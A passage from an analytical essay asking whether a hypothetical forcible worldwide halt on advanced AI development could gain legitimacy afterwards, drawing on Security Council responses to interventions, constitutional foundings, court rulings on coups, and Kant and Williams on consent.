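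Some lawyers, among them Ruth Wedgwood, saw tacit approval in the defeat of this draft resolution. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos, in *The Kosovo Crisis*, call the defeat a "non-event" because the Council decided nothing. The voting record supports this view. Five of the twelve states that voted no were NATO members, and two others, Argentina and Gabon, had spoken against the bombing in the Council two days earlier. Argentina and other states objected to the draft because it took a selective view of the legal issues. Christopher Greenwood, who believes the intervention was lawful and later represented Britain in court over it, also accepts that failing to condemn an action is not the same as authorizing it.

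The bombing stopped on 10 June, and the same day the Council adopted Resolution 1244 by 14 votes to none, with China abstaining. The resolution welcomed Yugoslavia's acceptance of the peace terms, placed Kosovo under UN administration and authorized an international force, which NATO led, but it neither condemned nor approved the bombing.

Alain Pellet, a French international lawyer, argued that this was still an endorsement. He reasoned that aggression is a crime, and a crime can have no lawful consequences, so the Council could not have approved the results if it had regarded the bombing as aggression. The German lawyer Bruno Simma, later a judge at the International Court of Justice, replied persuasively that the Council often has to build on situations that involve illegal acts, because somebody has to deal with them. Doing so does not mean that it approves of those acts.

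The previous October, the Council had similarly endorsed agreements to admit outside observers to Kosovo, which Yugoslavia had signed under threat of NATO air strikes. The endorsement, Resolution 1203, did not mention the threat. Chesterman points out that the threat might have made the agreements void, since a treaty obtained by the unlawful threat of force has no legal effect. Governments might similarly sign agreements with whoever enforced a halt because they feared another attack, and a UN endorsement would not show that they had signed freely.

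Resolution 1244 also set an unusual duration for the foreign presence, which was to last twelve months and then continue "unless the Security Council decides otherwise". Ending it therefore takes a new resolution, which any of the three NATO powers with a veto could block. Lawyers call this a reverse veto. NATO troops were still in Kosovo a quarter of a century later. If the Council authorized a permanent member to enforce the halt on the same terms, that member alone could keep the authorization in force.

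### Iraq

In early 2003 the United States, Britain and their allies withdrew a draft Security Council resolution authorizing force against Iraq because it had no chance of passing. They invaded in March without it, arguing that Iraq had broken the terms of the 1991 ceasefire and that this revived the Council's authorization for the Gulf War. The French president, Jacques Chirac, said France would not accept a resolution that legitimized the invasion.

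Two months later France voted for Resolution 1483, which recognized the powers and duties of the United States and Britain as occupying states in Iraq. Chirac had not necessarily changed his mind, since the law of occupation applies to any army that controls foreign territory, whether or not its war was lawful. In October the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1511, which authorized a multinational force to maintain security. This gave a UN mandate to a force made up largely of troops already in Iraq.

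The Council helped rebuild Iraq without condemning the invasion. Vinuesa writes that this could be seen as merely the consequence of a *fait accompli*, which seems the natural reading. In September 2004, when all these resolutions were already in force, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan told the BBC that the invasion had been illegal. The resolutions had only one of the four possible effects of later endorsement, which was to give the occupiers authority for what came next.

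The Security Council limited the length of the military mandate more carefully in Iraq than in Kosovo. The mandate was to expire when Iraq had completed its political transition, and from 2004 the Council also promised to end it if the Iraqi government asked. But the occupiers had helped to form the 2004 government, so its requests for the troops to stay are weaker evidence of consent than those of the governments Iraqis later elected.

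### Illegal but legitimate

Many lawyers who thought the Kosovo bombing was unlawful did not think it was wrong. The best-known statement of this view came in 2000 from the Independent International Commission on Kosovo, a group of experts set up by Sweden's prime minister, which called the intervention "illegal but legitimate". The commission considered it illegal because the Security Council had not approved it beforehand, but justified because diplomatic options had run out and the bombing freed most of Kosovo's people from a long oppression.

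Simma held a similar view before the bombing began. He wrote that only "a thin red line" separated NATO's action from legality, but that NATO should treat it as a single exception. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese thought the action was morally justified but illegal, and that it might eventually lead to a new rule allowing such interventions. A few months later he concluded that no such rule had yet emerged.

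Thomas Franck, an American lawyer, developed the idea furthest in *Recourse to Force* (2002). He compared such cases to that of Dudley and Stephens, two English sailors adrift in a lifeboat in 1884 who killed and ate the dying cabin boy. The court convicted them of murder, but they served only six months. Franck thought states and UN bodies act somewhat like a jury, which can treat a breach leniently in extreme circumstances without changing the law. He saw the Council's responses in West Africa as approval after the fact.

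Franck's comparison fits an act like the halt, which would harm some people to save many more. But leniency towards that act would not authorize the regime, just as leniency towards Dudley and Stephens gave them no right to decide who should die in a later emergency.

Franchini and Tzanakopoulos dismiss "legitimate" as a legally irrelevant addition to a finding of illegality. They are right about the law, but people who ask whether the halt was justified are asking about more than the law. Chesterman's objection is more practical. He fears that a recognised right to intervene would mostly serve states acting in bad faith, and he thinks the Kosovo debate wrongly offered only a choice between bombing and doing nothing. Advocates of a halt face the same question of whether they have left out alternatives. The commission's second reason also depends on the outcome. Serbian forces expelled hundreds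 of thousands of people during the bombing, and if NATO had lost, few would have called the campaign legitimate.

### Two invasions in 1979

Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and overthrew the Khmer Rouge, whose rule had killed well over a million people. On 15 January 1979 thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members voted for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of foreign forces, but the Soviet Union, Vietnam's ally, vetoed the resolution. The General Assembly, where every state has a vote and none has a veto, called for withdrawal that November by 91 votes to 21. It also let the Khmer Rouge government keep Cambodia's seat.

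In April 1979 Tanzania overthrew Idi Amin, Uganda's dictator, who had also killed a great many of his own people. The Security Council took no action, and other governments soon recognised his successors. Vietnam and Tanzania both mainly cited earlier attacks across their borders, and neither claimed a right to rescue another country's people from their rulers. The two interventions were probably received differently in large part because China and the United States opposed Vietnam, while Amin had few allies left.

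What the two countries did after invading may also have mattered. Tanzania's troops left Uganda in 1981, but Vietnam's stayed in Cambodia until 1989 and supported a government it had installed. Some of the states that demanded withdrawal may have been glad that the Khmer Rouge had gone, and could have accepted the invasion while rejecting the regime that followed, a distinction also made for the halt.

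In January 1999, twenty years after Vietnam invaded Cambodia, Annan said of the intervention that "the international community came to accept it". By then Vietnamese troops had been gone for ten years and Cambodians had voted in elections run by the UN. His remark is a fair description of how opinion had changed, but an official's statement does not give permission on the world's behalf.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

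Preventive strikes on nuclear sites are the closest parallel to the halt. The attacker acts because of what a technology might do in a few years, usually against the target's wishes and other governments' advice.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nearly complete French-built reactor near Baghdad. Israel claimed self-defence, saying that Iraq would have used the reactor to make nuclear weapons. Iraq was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors had access to the site. On 19 June the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, strongly condemning the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and stating that Iraq was entitled to redress. The United States, Israel's closest ally, voted in favour after making sure that the text contained no sanctions. The General Assembly went further in November, calling the raid an act of aggression.

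The Security Council never withdrew its condemnation of Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, but some people later approved of the raid. After the 1991 Gulf War, Dick Cheney, then US defense secretary, thanked the general who had commanded Israel's air force for making the American task easier. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the raid gave Iraq's leaders a reason to start a secret weapons programme with far more money and staff. So one of the best-known cases of later approval may rest on a mistaken account of what the act achieved.

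In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in eastern Syria that UN inspectors later judged very likely to have been a secret reactor. Hardly any government objected. Syria complained only that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace, since a stronger protest would have drawn attention to what it had been building. Other governments may have stayed silent because they approved or because they had nothing to gain by speaking.

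Israel attacked nuclear and military sites across Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of Iran's main nuclear facilities on 22 June. Washington told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence, meaning the defence of another state. Many international lawyers rejected this because they saw no evidence that an Iranian nuclear attack was imminent. The G7 leaders affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while the BRICS states, which include China, India and Brazil, condemned the strikes as a breach of international law. The Council held emergency meetings but adopted nothing. Russia, China and Pakistan drafted a resolution demanding a ceasefire, but it never came to a vote.

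On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a war on Iran much larger than the earlier strikes, citing its nuclear programme among other reasons, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at neighbouring countries that had American bases. On 11 March the Council adopted Resolution 2817, with Russia and China abstaining. The resolution condemned Iran's attacks on those neighbours but contained no judgment on the attack that had started the war.

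The Council approved none of these strikes. Governments condemned the strike on Osirak in 1981 but did much less about the later ones, which could somewhat encourage anyone planning a halt. But Israel and the United States struck a country with few powerful allies willing to fight for it, whereas a worldwide halt would also have to disable laboratories in the United States and China.

### What explains the responses

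| Intervention | Permanent member acting or protecting the intervener | Did a recognised government agree? | Council's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam in Cambodia, 1978–79 | Soviet Union | No | 13–2 for withdrawal, vetoed |
| Israel at Osirak, 1981 | None | No | Condemned, 15–0 |
| United States in Grenada, 1983 | United States | Disputed | 11–1 against the invasion, vetoed |
| West African states in Liberia, 1990 | None | Disputed | Commended |
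| West African states in Sierra Leone, 1998 | None | Yes, the exiled president | Commended |
| NATO in Kosovo, 1999 | United States, Britain, France | No | Condemnation defeated, aftermath managed |
| United States and Britain in Iraq, 2003 | United States, Britain | No | Aftermath managed |
| Israel and the United States in Iran, 2025 | United States | No | No resolution |

The veto is the best explanation for the Council's responses, though eight such varied cases cannot prove a general rule. The Council condemned an intervention only where no permanent member would protect the intervener. It praised one only where no permanent member objected and a local leader with some claim to office wanted the troops.

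Good motives do not explain the pattern, since Vietnam ended one of the century's worst regimes and received little thanks. Success explains only part of it. The Council condemned Israel's raid twelve days after it destroyed its target, but praised ECOWAS in 1992 even though the peace in Liberia had collapsed. Victory mostly affects what happens afterwards. Once NATO controlled Kosovo and the Americans controlled Iraq, other governments needed them to get anything done there, whatever they thought of the bombing or the invasion.

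Governments may also withhold approval from an act they welcome because they fear the next one. Germany's foreign minister supported NATO's decision on Kosovo but told parliament in October 1998 that it "must not become a precedent". France's foreign minister and Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, called Kosovo an exception. Vladimir Putin still cited it in 2014 to justify annexing Crimea. A government that was privately relieved when someone halted a technology by force would have the same reason to refuse its endorsement. If it said that one actor may do this when the danger seems great enough, other actors would invoke that principle to justify their own use of force.

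### What a council with vetoes can show

If an intervening state can veto a Security Council condemnation, observers cannot infer the other members' views from the lack of one. General Assembly votes are a better guide. After the United States invaded Grenada in 1983 with the support of several small Caribbean states, it vetoed the Council's resolution against the invasion, and the Assembly then deplored the invasion by 108 votes to 9. The Assembly cannot authorize force as the Council can, and its members vote with their allies in mind, but no single state can veto its resolutions.

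Positive approval from the Council counts for more, because the intervener's rivals have to let it pass. Chesterman argues that the need for nine votes and no veto ensures that a substantial body of world opinion agrees to an action. He also documents how governments can obtain those votes. Before the Council authorized the Gulf War in 1990, the United States promised financial help to several members. Yemen voted against and lost $70 million a year in American aid. Minutes after the vote, a US diplomat reportedly told Yemen's representative that it was "the most expensive no vote you ever cast". Most governments supported that war, and the Council authorized it in advance. An actor who had just disabled the world's most advanced computers could offer and threaten far more.

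The UN's response would therefore depend largely on who carried out the halt. If a company or small group did it without a powerful protector, the Security Council could condemn it as freely as it condemned the raid on Osirak. If the United States or China did it, no condemnation could pass. Other governments would then have to choose between leaving the regime entirely under the enforcer's control and giving it a UN mandate in the hope of some say over inspections and the use of force. Many would probably choose the mandate, as they did in Kosovo and Iraq. The mandate could bring the regime under some outside control, especially if it had an end date, but it would be very weak evidence that the world had consented to the halt.

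## Can a founding or a revolution be authorized by the people it brings into being?

Some political acts create the body that later approves them, whereas the governments on the Security Council existed before the interventions they judged. A group of colonies declares itself a nation, or a convention drafts a constitution for a people that has never voted as one, and two generations later that people celebrates the act every year. An advocate of the halt might hope for something similar. Nobody can speak for humanity today, but the regime might in time create a worldwide public with its own institutions, and that public might look back on the halt as its founding.

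### Rousseau's lawgiver

Rousseau gives the classic statement of the difficulty in *The Social Contract* (1762). He thinks laws should come from the people who live under them. But a people without good laws lacks the judgement and public spirit to recognise them, because people acquire those qualities by living under good laws. For such a people to choose well, Rousseau writes, "the effect would have to become the cause".

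Rousseau's solution is the lawgiver, an exceptionally wise person, often a foreigner, who drafts the laws. The lawgiver may not use force, and he cannot rely on argument, since people would not yet understand his reasons. Rousseau thinks this is why founders have always claimed that their laws came from the gods. He also requires that the lawgiver hold no power over the people, as when Lycurgus gave up the throne before giving Sparta its laws, and that nothing he drafts become law until the people approve it in a free vote.

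This doesn't really solve the problem. If voters can't follow the reasons for a law and accept it because they think a god dictated it, their consent is not informed. But the safeguards do separate the person who proposes the laws from the person who rules, and the actor behind the halt would do both. Soares's hope that such an actor would later hand the larger decisions back resembles the story of Lycurgus, except that Lycurgus gave up his power first. The actor would have to keep its power until somebody else could enforce the ban.

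Rousseau also distinguishes a lawgiver from a tyrant by timing. He says usurpers choose or create moments of public terror to pass laws that people would never accept when calm. An advocate can fairly answer that the danger from AGI, not the actor, determines when the act takes place. That answer doesn't cover permanent rules that the actor proposes while the public is still frightened. Rousseau also thinks it absurd for a will to bind itself for the future, so in his view a people that voted for a permanent ban could still repeal it.

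The puzzle also fits AI less well than it first appears to. Rousseau has in mind people without settled laws, but billions of people already live under constitutions, vote and argue about policy. An advocate who says these people cannot judge the halt until they have learned from it needs to explain what they could not learn from published evidence instead.

### Who signed the Declaration of Independence?

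In July 1776 the delegates of thirteen British colonies declared independence "by Authority of the good People of these Colonies". The French philosopher Jacques Derrida discussed this claim in a 1976 lecture in Virginia. The signers claimed to act for an independent people, but no such people existed to appoint them until the Declaration took effect. Derrida concluded that "the signature invents the signer" (quoted in Critical Legal Thinking's *Declarations of Independence*, 2013). He thought it impossible to decide whether the signers were reporting that the people were already free or making them free by saying so, and he thought the text depended on this ambiguity. The signers' appeal to God as "the Supreme Judge of the world" makes up for the missing authority with one that preceded the Declaration.

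The political theorist Hannah Arendt was less troubled by the gap. In *On Revolution* (1963), she distinguishes two ideas in "We hold these truths to be self-evident". "We hold" expresses an agreement among equals, which she admired. "Self-evident" refers to a truth that compels everyone whether they agree or not, and she thought the founders didn't need it. She thought the new republic's authority came from the founding itself, in which people deliberated together and made promises to one another.

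Bonnie Honig's *Declarations of Independence* (1991) compares Arendt's and Derrida's readings and finds Arendt careless in dismissing the appeals to God and self-evident truth. Like Derrida, Honig thinks a founding has to rely on something it cannot supply for itself, so better drafting would not have removed that dependence. But she keeps Arendt's idea that a founding can gain authority afterwards, as later generations add to it, amend it and contest it.

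The gap was narrower in 1776 than Derrida's reading suggests. Virginia's convention had instructed its delegates in May to propose independence. New York's delegates abstained from the vote on 2 July because they lacked instructions, and New York approved independence a week later. The colonies already had assemblies that could give or withhold permission, even if some had no standing under British law. Colonists who opposed independence fared worse. Historians estimate that about a fifth of white colonists stayed loyal to Britain, and some 60,000 loyalists left.

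Derrida's account of how foundings work gives no test for telling good ones from bad, so it can't show that the halt is legitimate. If founders always claim an authority that does not yet exist, an advocate of the halt could argue that it is in no worse position than the founding of the United States. But the leader of any coup could make the same argument by claiming to act for a new people.

### The Convention that exceeded its instructions

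The United States Constitution is a better test, because its framers broke the existing rules and then asked for approval. The Articles of Confederation, the states' first common charter, could be changed only with the agreement of Congress and all thirteen state legislatures. Rhode Island alone had blocked a proposed import duty in 1782, and it refused to send anyone to the convention that Congress called in February 1787 for the sole purpose of revising the Articles. Delegates from the other twelve states met in secret, wrote an entirely new constitution, and provided in Article VII that it would take effect among the ratifying states once special conventions in nine states had approved it.

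James Madison, one of the main drafters, defended this in *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays. In *Federalist No. 38*, he notes that Lycurgus had to mix violence with superstition, and he considers the American method an improvement. In *Federalist No. 40* (1788), he answers the charge that the Convention exceeded its powers. He argues that it had instructions both to revise the Articles and to produce an adequate government, and that if the two conflicted, the more important aim should prevail. He admits that requiring ratification by only nine states instead of all thirteen broke the rules. But he says the Convention had only made a proposal, which would be worthless if the people rejected it, and that their approval would cure any earlier irregularity.

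Madison's defence is weaker than it sounds when applied to the halt. The Convention's irregular act was to write a document and send it out, and no one had to obey the document until the people had approved it through conventions. The actor behind the halt would put its rules into force first and seek approval afterwards, if at all.

In *Federalist No. 43*, Madison gives a different argument for setting the unanimity rule aside, appealing to necessity, self-preservation, and the principle that political institutions exist for the safety and happiness of society. Advocates of the halt make a similar argument about extinction. Both arguments address whether an action is justified, not whether people consented to it. Many opponents of the Constitution also thought the danger was exaggerated.

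The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman gives the fullest modern version of the view that later approval can legitimize an illegal founding. In the first two volumes of *We the People* (1991 and 1998), he argues that the American founders broke the law and earned their authority through a long public contest that they could have lost. Congress forwarded the proposed Constitution to the states without endorsing it, state legislatures called conventions, and opponents stood for election to them. Each institution that cooperated made the illegality easier to accept. He finds a similar pattern after the Civil War, when Congress would not readmit most Southern states until they had ratified the Fourteenth Amendment.

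Akhil Amar, another constitutional scholar, denies that the founders acted illegally. He treats the Articles as a treaty between sovereign states. The states had broken it so often, he argues, that each was free to leave it, and a majority of the people in each state had the right to change their government. If Amar is right, the founding is no precedent for curing an illegality. If Ackerman is right, it is a precedent only for an actor whose opponents have a real chance of winning. They had one in 1788, as the close votes show. (Two switched votes would have reversed New York's decision, and ten would have reversed that of Massachusetts.)

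| State | Date | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | February 1788 | 187 | 168 |
| New Hampshire (the ninth state) | June 1788 | 57 | 47 |
| Virginia | June 1788 | 89 | 79 |
| New York | July 1788 | 30 | 27 |
| North Carolina | November 1789 | 194 | 77 |
| Rhode Island | May 1790 | 34 | 32 |

The ratification process was flawed, however. In Pennsylvania, a crowd dragged two absent assemblymen back to their seats to give the assembly the quorum it needed to call a ratifying convention. By the time New York voted, the new union already existed, so the state's delegates could only decide whether to join it, not whether to keep the Articles of Confederation.

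### Who approved, and who had no say

In most states, only men who owned property or paid taxes could vote for delegates to the conventions on ratifying the US Constitution. Virginia, South Carolina and Georgia also limited the vote to white men, while New York opened it to all free adult men. In 1913 the historian Charles Beard estimated that about 160,000 people voted, or some 4% of the population counted in the 1790 census. Later historians rejected much of his account of the founders' motives and thought he understated how many men were entitled to vote, but they did not dispute that the voters were a small minority of the population.

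Ratification of the Constitution excluded nearly all women, the Native nations whose land the new government would claim, and some 700,000 enslaved people, about 18% of the population. The enslaved had the most to lose, since Article I prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808. Madison's argument assumes that the people who approve are the people the irregularity affects. These groups were affected, but the approval came from others, including some who claimed to own the enslaved.

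Rhode Island is an example of a group that voted against a founding and was then pressed to join. Its legislature put the Constitution to a popular vote in March 1788, and voters rejected it by about 2,700 to 240 (surviving counts differ by a few votes). The margin exaggerates the opposition, because most supporters, who were strongest in Providence and Newport, did not vote. The legislature then repeatedly refused to call a convention. By 1790 every other state had joined, and Providence was threatening to break away from Rhode Island. That May the United States Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with the state and demand payment of its debts. The House had not yet voted on the bill when a Rhode Island convention ratified the Constitution by two votes.

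It is hard to say whether this was consent. Any state may stop trading with a neighbour, and losing a benefit that others are free to withhold is different from being attacked. But a small state surrounded by a union that controlled its trade had little real choice, and two years earlier it had said clearly what it wanted. Governments would face heavier pressure after the halt, because the actor would already have used force and no country could remain outside. Even in Rhode Island's case, the new government waited for the state's formal agreement. By then George Washington had been president for thirteen months, and Congress had passed many laws without claiming that they bound Rhode Islanders.

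### How courts have treated successful coups

Judges sometimes have to decide whether a government that seized power has become lawful. Many have relied on the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who wanted a theory of law free from moral judgements. In his account, each law is valid because a higher law authorizes it, and the chain ends in a basic norm (*Grundnorm*) that lawyers presuppose, namely that people should follow the constitution. If revolutionaries replace the constitution and people mostly obey the new one, the basic norm has changed. Rasool (2019), in *An Analysis of the Supreme Court of Pakistans Application of Kelsens Grundnorm*, explains that the theory includes no judgement of how the revolutionaries came to power.

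Pakistan's Supreme Court adopted this reasoning in *Pakistan v Dosso* (1958). President Iskander Mirza had annulled the constitution on 7 October. A council of elders had earlier found a man named Dosso and others guilty of murder under a frontier law, and the men argued that their treatment breached constitutional rights. The judges held that a successful revolution makes law, so the courts had to test the frontier law against Mirza's new order rather than the annulled constitution. According to the Indian magazine Frontline, the court heard the case on the sixth day after the coup. The day after the judgment, General Ayub Khan removed Mirza and sent him into exile.

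Rousseau had objected two centuries earlier that if force creates a right, the right passes to whoever is stronger next. Mirza's case illustrates this, because the court had found his revolution effective and, by the same test, would have had to find the same of the general who overthrew him.

In *Asma Jilani* (1972) the court overruled Dosso. *Asma Jilani Case* (2024), a republished report of the judgment, records that the judges found its doctrine "wholly unsustainable". They said that a commander's oath binds him to defend the constitution, and that declaring martial law does not entitle him to abolish it. They held that General Yahya Khan, who had taken over from Ayub Khan in 1969, had ruled illegally, but Yahya had already resigned after losing a war with India. When General Zia-ul-Haq seized power in 1977, the court upheld his takeover on grounds of necessity.

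The leading British decision concerned Southern Rhodesia, where Ian Smith's white minority government had declared independence from Britain in 1965. In *Madzimbamuto v Lardner-Burke* (1968) the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for British territories, refused to recognise Smith's government. Lord Reid accepted that a usurper can become lawful over time, but said this could not happen while the legitimate government was still trying to regain control and might succeed. Smith ignored the ruling and held power for about another decade.

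In the Privy Council case, Lord Pearce thought courts could recognise a usurper's acts if they were needed for the ordinary running of the state and did not infringe citizens' lawful rights or help the usurpation. After the Civil War, American judges had similarly upheld marriages, contracts and property sales made under Confederate state governments. On this approach, a factory that obtained a chip permit from the regime could rely on it without either the factory or the court conceding that the regime had a right to rule.

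### Popular support or fear

In 1979 Maurice Bishop's movement overthrew the elected government of Grenada and suspended the constitution. In October 1983 rivals within his own regime killed him and several ministers, and American and Caribbean troops invaded days later. The accused killers argued that the court trying them had no authority because Bishop's illegal government had created it. McIntosh (1995), in *Kelsen in the 'Grenada Court'*, points out that if Bishop's regime had become lawful, the court would have been valid from the start, but the regime would also have destroyed the old constitution, on which the Governor-General relied when he took charge after the invasion.

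In *Mitchell v Director of Public Prosecutions*, Haynes, the president of Grenada's Court of Appeal, refused to treat success as enough. He held that a revolutionary government becomes lawful only if it meets four conditions:

1. The revolution has succeeded, so that the government is firmly established administratively and has no rival.
2. Its rule is effective, in that people by and large obey it.
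3. They obey because they accept and support it, and are not merely submitting to coercion or the fear of force.
4. The regime does not appear oppressive and undemocratic.

Each condition is a question of fact. Haynes thought that a majority's support was sufficient, that people could give it at the start or later, and that an election or referendum could prove it. The passage of time might or might not be enough. He feared that a weaker test would encourage ambitious officers to believe a few years of rule by force would make them lawful rulers. He found too little proof that Bishop had met the test Haynes set.

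The court nevertheless let the trial go ahead on grounds of necessity. Haynes's test has five parts. Exceptional circumstances that the constitution doesn't provide for must make immediate action imperative to protect some vital function of the state. There must be no other course reasonably available. The action must be reasonably necessary for peace, order and good government, and go no further. It must not impair citizens' just rights under the constitution. Its sole purpose and effect must not be to strengthen the revolution. An action that meets these conditions is valid only while the necessity lasts, and the authorities must then return to constitutional methods within a reasonable time.

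Haynes's two tests correspond closely to the act and the regime. If a laboratory were about to release a lethal system, shutting it down might satisfy the necessity test. An advocate would add that the necessity never ends, since someone can always build another system. But a lasting danger gives lawful governments time to act, as Haynes wanted, and does not explain why the actor should keep the power.

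The Court of Appeal of Fiji gave the fullest review of these rulings in *Republic of Fiji Islands v Prasad* (2001). In May 2000 gunmen took Fiji's prime minister hostage. The armed forces' commander, Frank Bainimarama, restored order, but he also declared the constitution abolished and installed a civilian government. Chandrika Prasad, a farmer driven from his home by the unrest, sued and won in the High Court. The new government appealed and asked the judges to confirm that it was lawful.

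The judges built on Haynes's conditions, though they doubted the fourth, since oppression may bear more on a regime's legitimacy than on its legality. They required the government to prove its case to a high standard. The commander had sworn that most people accepted the new order, but the judges wanted facts that supported this, not his belief. Tax offices and land registries had worked normally, but they would have done so under any government. The opposing side filed five volumes of statements from trade unions, religious bodies and other groups. Emergency rules restricted public protest, and the government had cancelled a permit for a peace rally and forbidden civil servants to wear blue in support of democracy. The judges said that under these restrictions, seven months of quiet compliance was hardly persuasive evidence of acceptance.

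They also thought a rival government need not be armed, and considered it relevant that the elected ministers were willing to return to office if the court upheld the constitution. The regime behind the halt would face this difficulty almost everywhere, since most governments would still be in place and claim the right to regulate AI in their own countries. Few people would be able to obey or disobey the halt. A baker cannot break a ban on training advanced AI, so her compliance is not evidence of her opinion, and the test would have to focus on engineers, chipmakers and officials.

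The courts have not been consistent, as the cases that the Fijian judges reviewed, together with *Asma Jilani* and their own decision, make plain:

| Case | Regime in control when the court ruled? | Ruling on the regime |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, *Dosso* (1958) | Yes | Lawful |
| Uganda, *Matovu* (1966) | Yes | Lawful |
| Southern Rhodesia, *Madzimbamuto* (1968) | Yes, but the court sat in London | Unlawful |
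| Pakistan, *Asma Jilani* (1972) | No | Unlawful |
| Seychelles, *Vallabhaji* (1981) | Yes | Lawful from the start |
| Grenada, *Mitchell* (mid-1980s) | No | Not shown to be lawful |
| Lesotho, *Mokotso* (late 1980s) | Yes | Lawful |
| Fiji, *Prasad* (2001) | Yes | Unlawful |

In every case but Fiji's, judges sitting in the country accepted a regime that was still in power and rejected one that had lost it. They may have weighed the evidence honestly, since a regime that lasts is more likely to have support, but they also had reason to fear dismissal. A court's recognition of a sitting regime is therefore weak evidence that people consented to it. In Lesotho, the chief justice cited the street celebrations that followed a 1986 coup. Soldiers overthrew that regime four years later, and the courts recognised its successor.

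The Seychelles judges held that once a coup government has won acceptance, it counts as lawful from its first day. This is relation back applied to a government. As a result, a taxpayer owed tax under the regime's early decrees.

Dziedzic (2019) reports in *Landmark and Limitations* that Fiji's interim government largely accepted the decision against it. But it did not restore the prime minister whom the gunmen had taken hostage. Fiji held new elections, and the interim prime minister won. In 2006 Bainimarama staged another coup. After the Court of Appeal ruled against his government in 2009, the president abolished the constitution and dismissed the judges.

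### Kant's reason to obey the result

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant argues that subjects never have a right to rebel, even against a ruler who abuses his power. Without a common authority, people can settle disputes about rights only by force, and rebels destroy the authority that exists. But once a revolution has succeeded and set up a new constitution, citizens must obey the new government despite its unlawful beginning. They must do so for the same reason, since a second rebellion would destroy the common authority again.

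Kant's view helps an advocate of the halt in one respect, because it offers a reason to comply with a regime that began with a wrong, without requiring anyone to pretend that they agreed to it. But that reason depends on the new regime being the authority that keeps the peace and runs the courts. After the halt, existing states would still do both, and the regime would enforce only one prohibition. A German who disobeyed the regime would be rejecting a power that had intruded on her country's legal order, and Kant's argument seems to favour that legal order.

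Kant would also have condemned a plan to disable every advanced laboratory by surprise. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he proposes that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with being made public. Rebellion is one of his examples, because a people that announced its intention to rebel whenever it saw fit would defeat its own purpose. Announcing the plan against the laboratories would defeat it in the same way. The test may be too strict, since police also keep raids secret, but they act under a public law that permits raids, and no such law would cover this plan.

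### What a constitution leaves open

Americans could change the Constitution of 1787 through Article V, which lets two-thirds of both houses of Congress propose an amendment and three-quarters of the states ratify it. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, and the Nineteenth secured women's right to vote in 1920. Before either amendment, the abolitionist Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, insisted that "We the People" in the preamble did not mean white people only. He was claiming a place in a founding that had excluded him, which is much what Honig means by taking a founding up again. This history is the best case for approval by later generations, because people who once had no say gained the power to change the terms and used it.

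The amendments gave the government a better claim to govern the people alive after them, but they did not supply the consent missing in 1788. Most people enslaved at that time died in slavery, and it took a civil war to free the rest.

A regime to enforce the halt could also include an amendment procedure. An advocate of the halt might object that a mistaken repeal could be fatal, whereas a country can usually survive a bad constitutional amendment. One compromise would follow Article V of the US Constitution, which made the clause on importing enslaved people unamendable only until 1808. The regime could likewise fix its ban for twenty years and then allow revision by a large majority. The 1808 provision was chosen to protect slave traders, but the same method can serve other purposes. The ban would still be imposed on everyone who disagreed with it during those twenty years.

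A country can also replace its government without giving up its constitution. When Thomas Jefferson defeated President John Adams in 1800, the Constitution stayed in force. Under the halt, one actor would both write the ban and enforce it, so anyone who wanted a different enforcer would have to challenge the ban's only protector. Separating the two roles would let people dismiss a bad enforcer and keep the ban.

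The Constitution's first critics had also lived under the Articles of Confederation, and their states kept their own governments and laws, so they could compare the new order with the old. People who remembered life before the halt could do the same at first. But if the regime lasted a century, none of them would be left, and its supporters might have written much of the record.

Lastly, the American founding had outsiders who could judge it independently. Loyalists in Britain and Canada could publish their complaints, and foreign governments could decide for themselves whether to deal with the new state. Readers can still compare the founders' account with those of the outsiders. Under a worldwide halt, critics would have no foreign country to write from, and a historian who doubted the regime's account would have only archives that the regime could reach.

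## How can the victor produce the approval that is supposed to justify its victory?

People who grew up under the halt would have learned about it from schools, news reports and records that its enforcer could control. If most of them approved of it, their approval might be a result of the victory, in which case it could hardly justify the victory.

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) that if people accept the justification for a coercive power only because that power made them accept it, their acceptance does not count. He called this the critical theory principle. He thought a state is legitimate only if it can offer the people it rules a justification that makes sense to them. Sparta offered no such justification to the Helots, whom it held down by force, and Williams regarded its rule over them as a kind of internal warfare. But a ruler could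 easily meet this demand by training people to accept whatever it told them, and the critical theory principle is meant to prevent that.

Williams's *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) supplies a test. Suppose people believe their society is just because their instructors taught them so, and they trust the instructors because that society appointed them. Williams imagines them asking whether they have any independent reason for that trust. If they find that they accept the claim only because of somebody's power, they have no reason to go on accepting it. A woman who approves of the halt could ask the same question about her approval. It passes the test if she would still approve after learning exactly how she came to do so.

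The word "sole" makes the test less severe than it first seems. Someone who had read the warnings about AGI before the halt and found them convincing would have a reason of their own, even if the regime's broadcasts later strengthened their opinion.

### Doubts about the test

In *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (2022), Ugur Aytac argues that Williams's principle rules out too much. He imagines a ruler who discriminates against one group of her subjects. The favoured group comes to feel a bond with her and accepts her rule only because of it. Her power has produced this acceptance, so under Williams's principle it does not count. But she has not coerced the favoured group, and she may share its bias. Aytac compares its members to a citizen who feels safer, perhaps too safe, after the police arrest a violent man, which changes her beliefs without coercing her.

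He would therefore discount acceptance only if the power that produced it also acts, directly or indirectly, on the people who accept. Approval produced by indoctrination in compulsory schools would still not count, nor would approval that depends on censorship, because a state that frightens newspapers into silence can mislead their readers.

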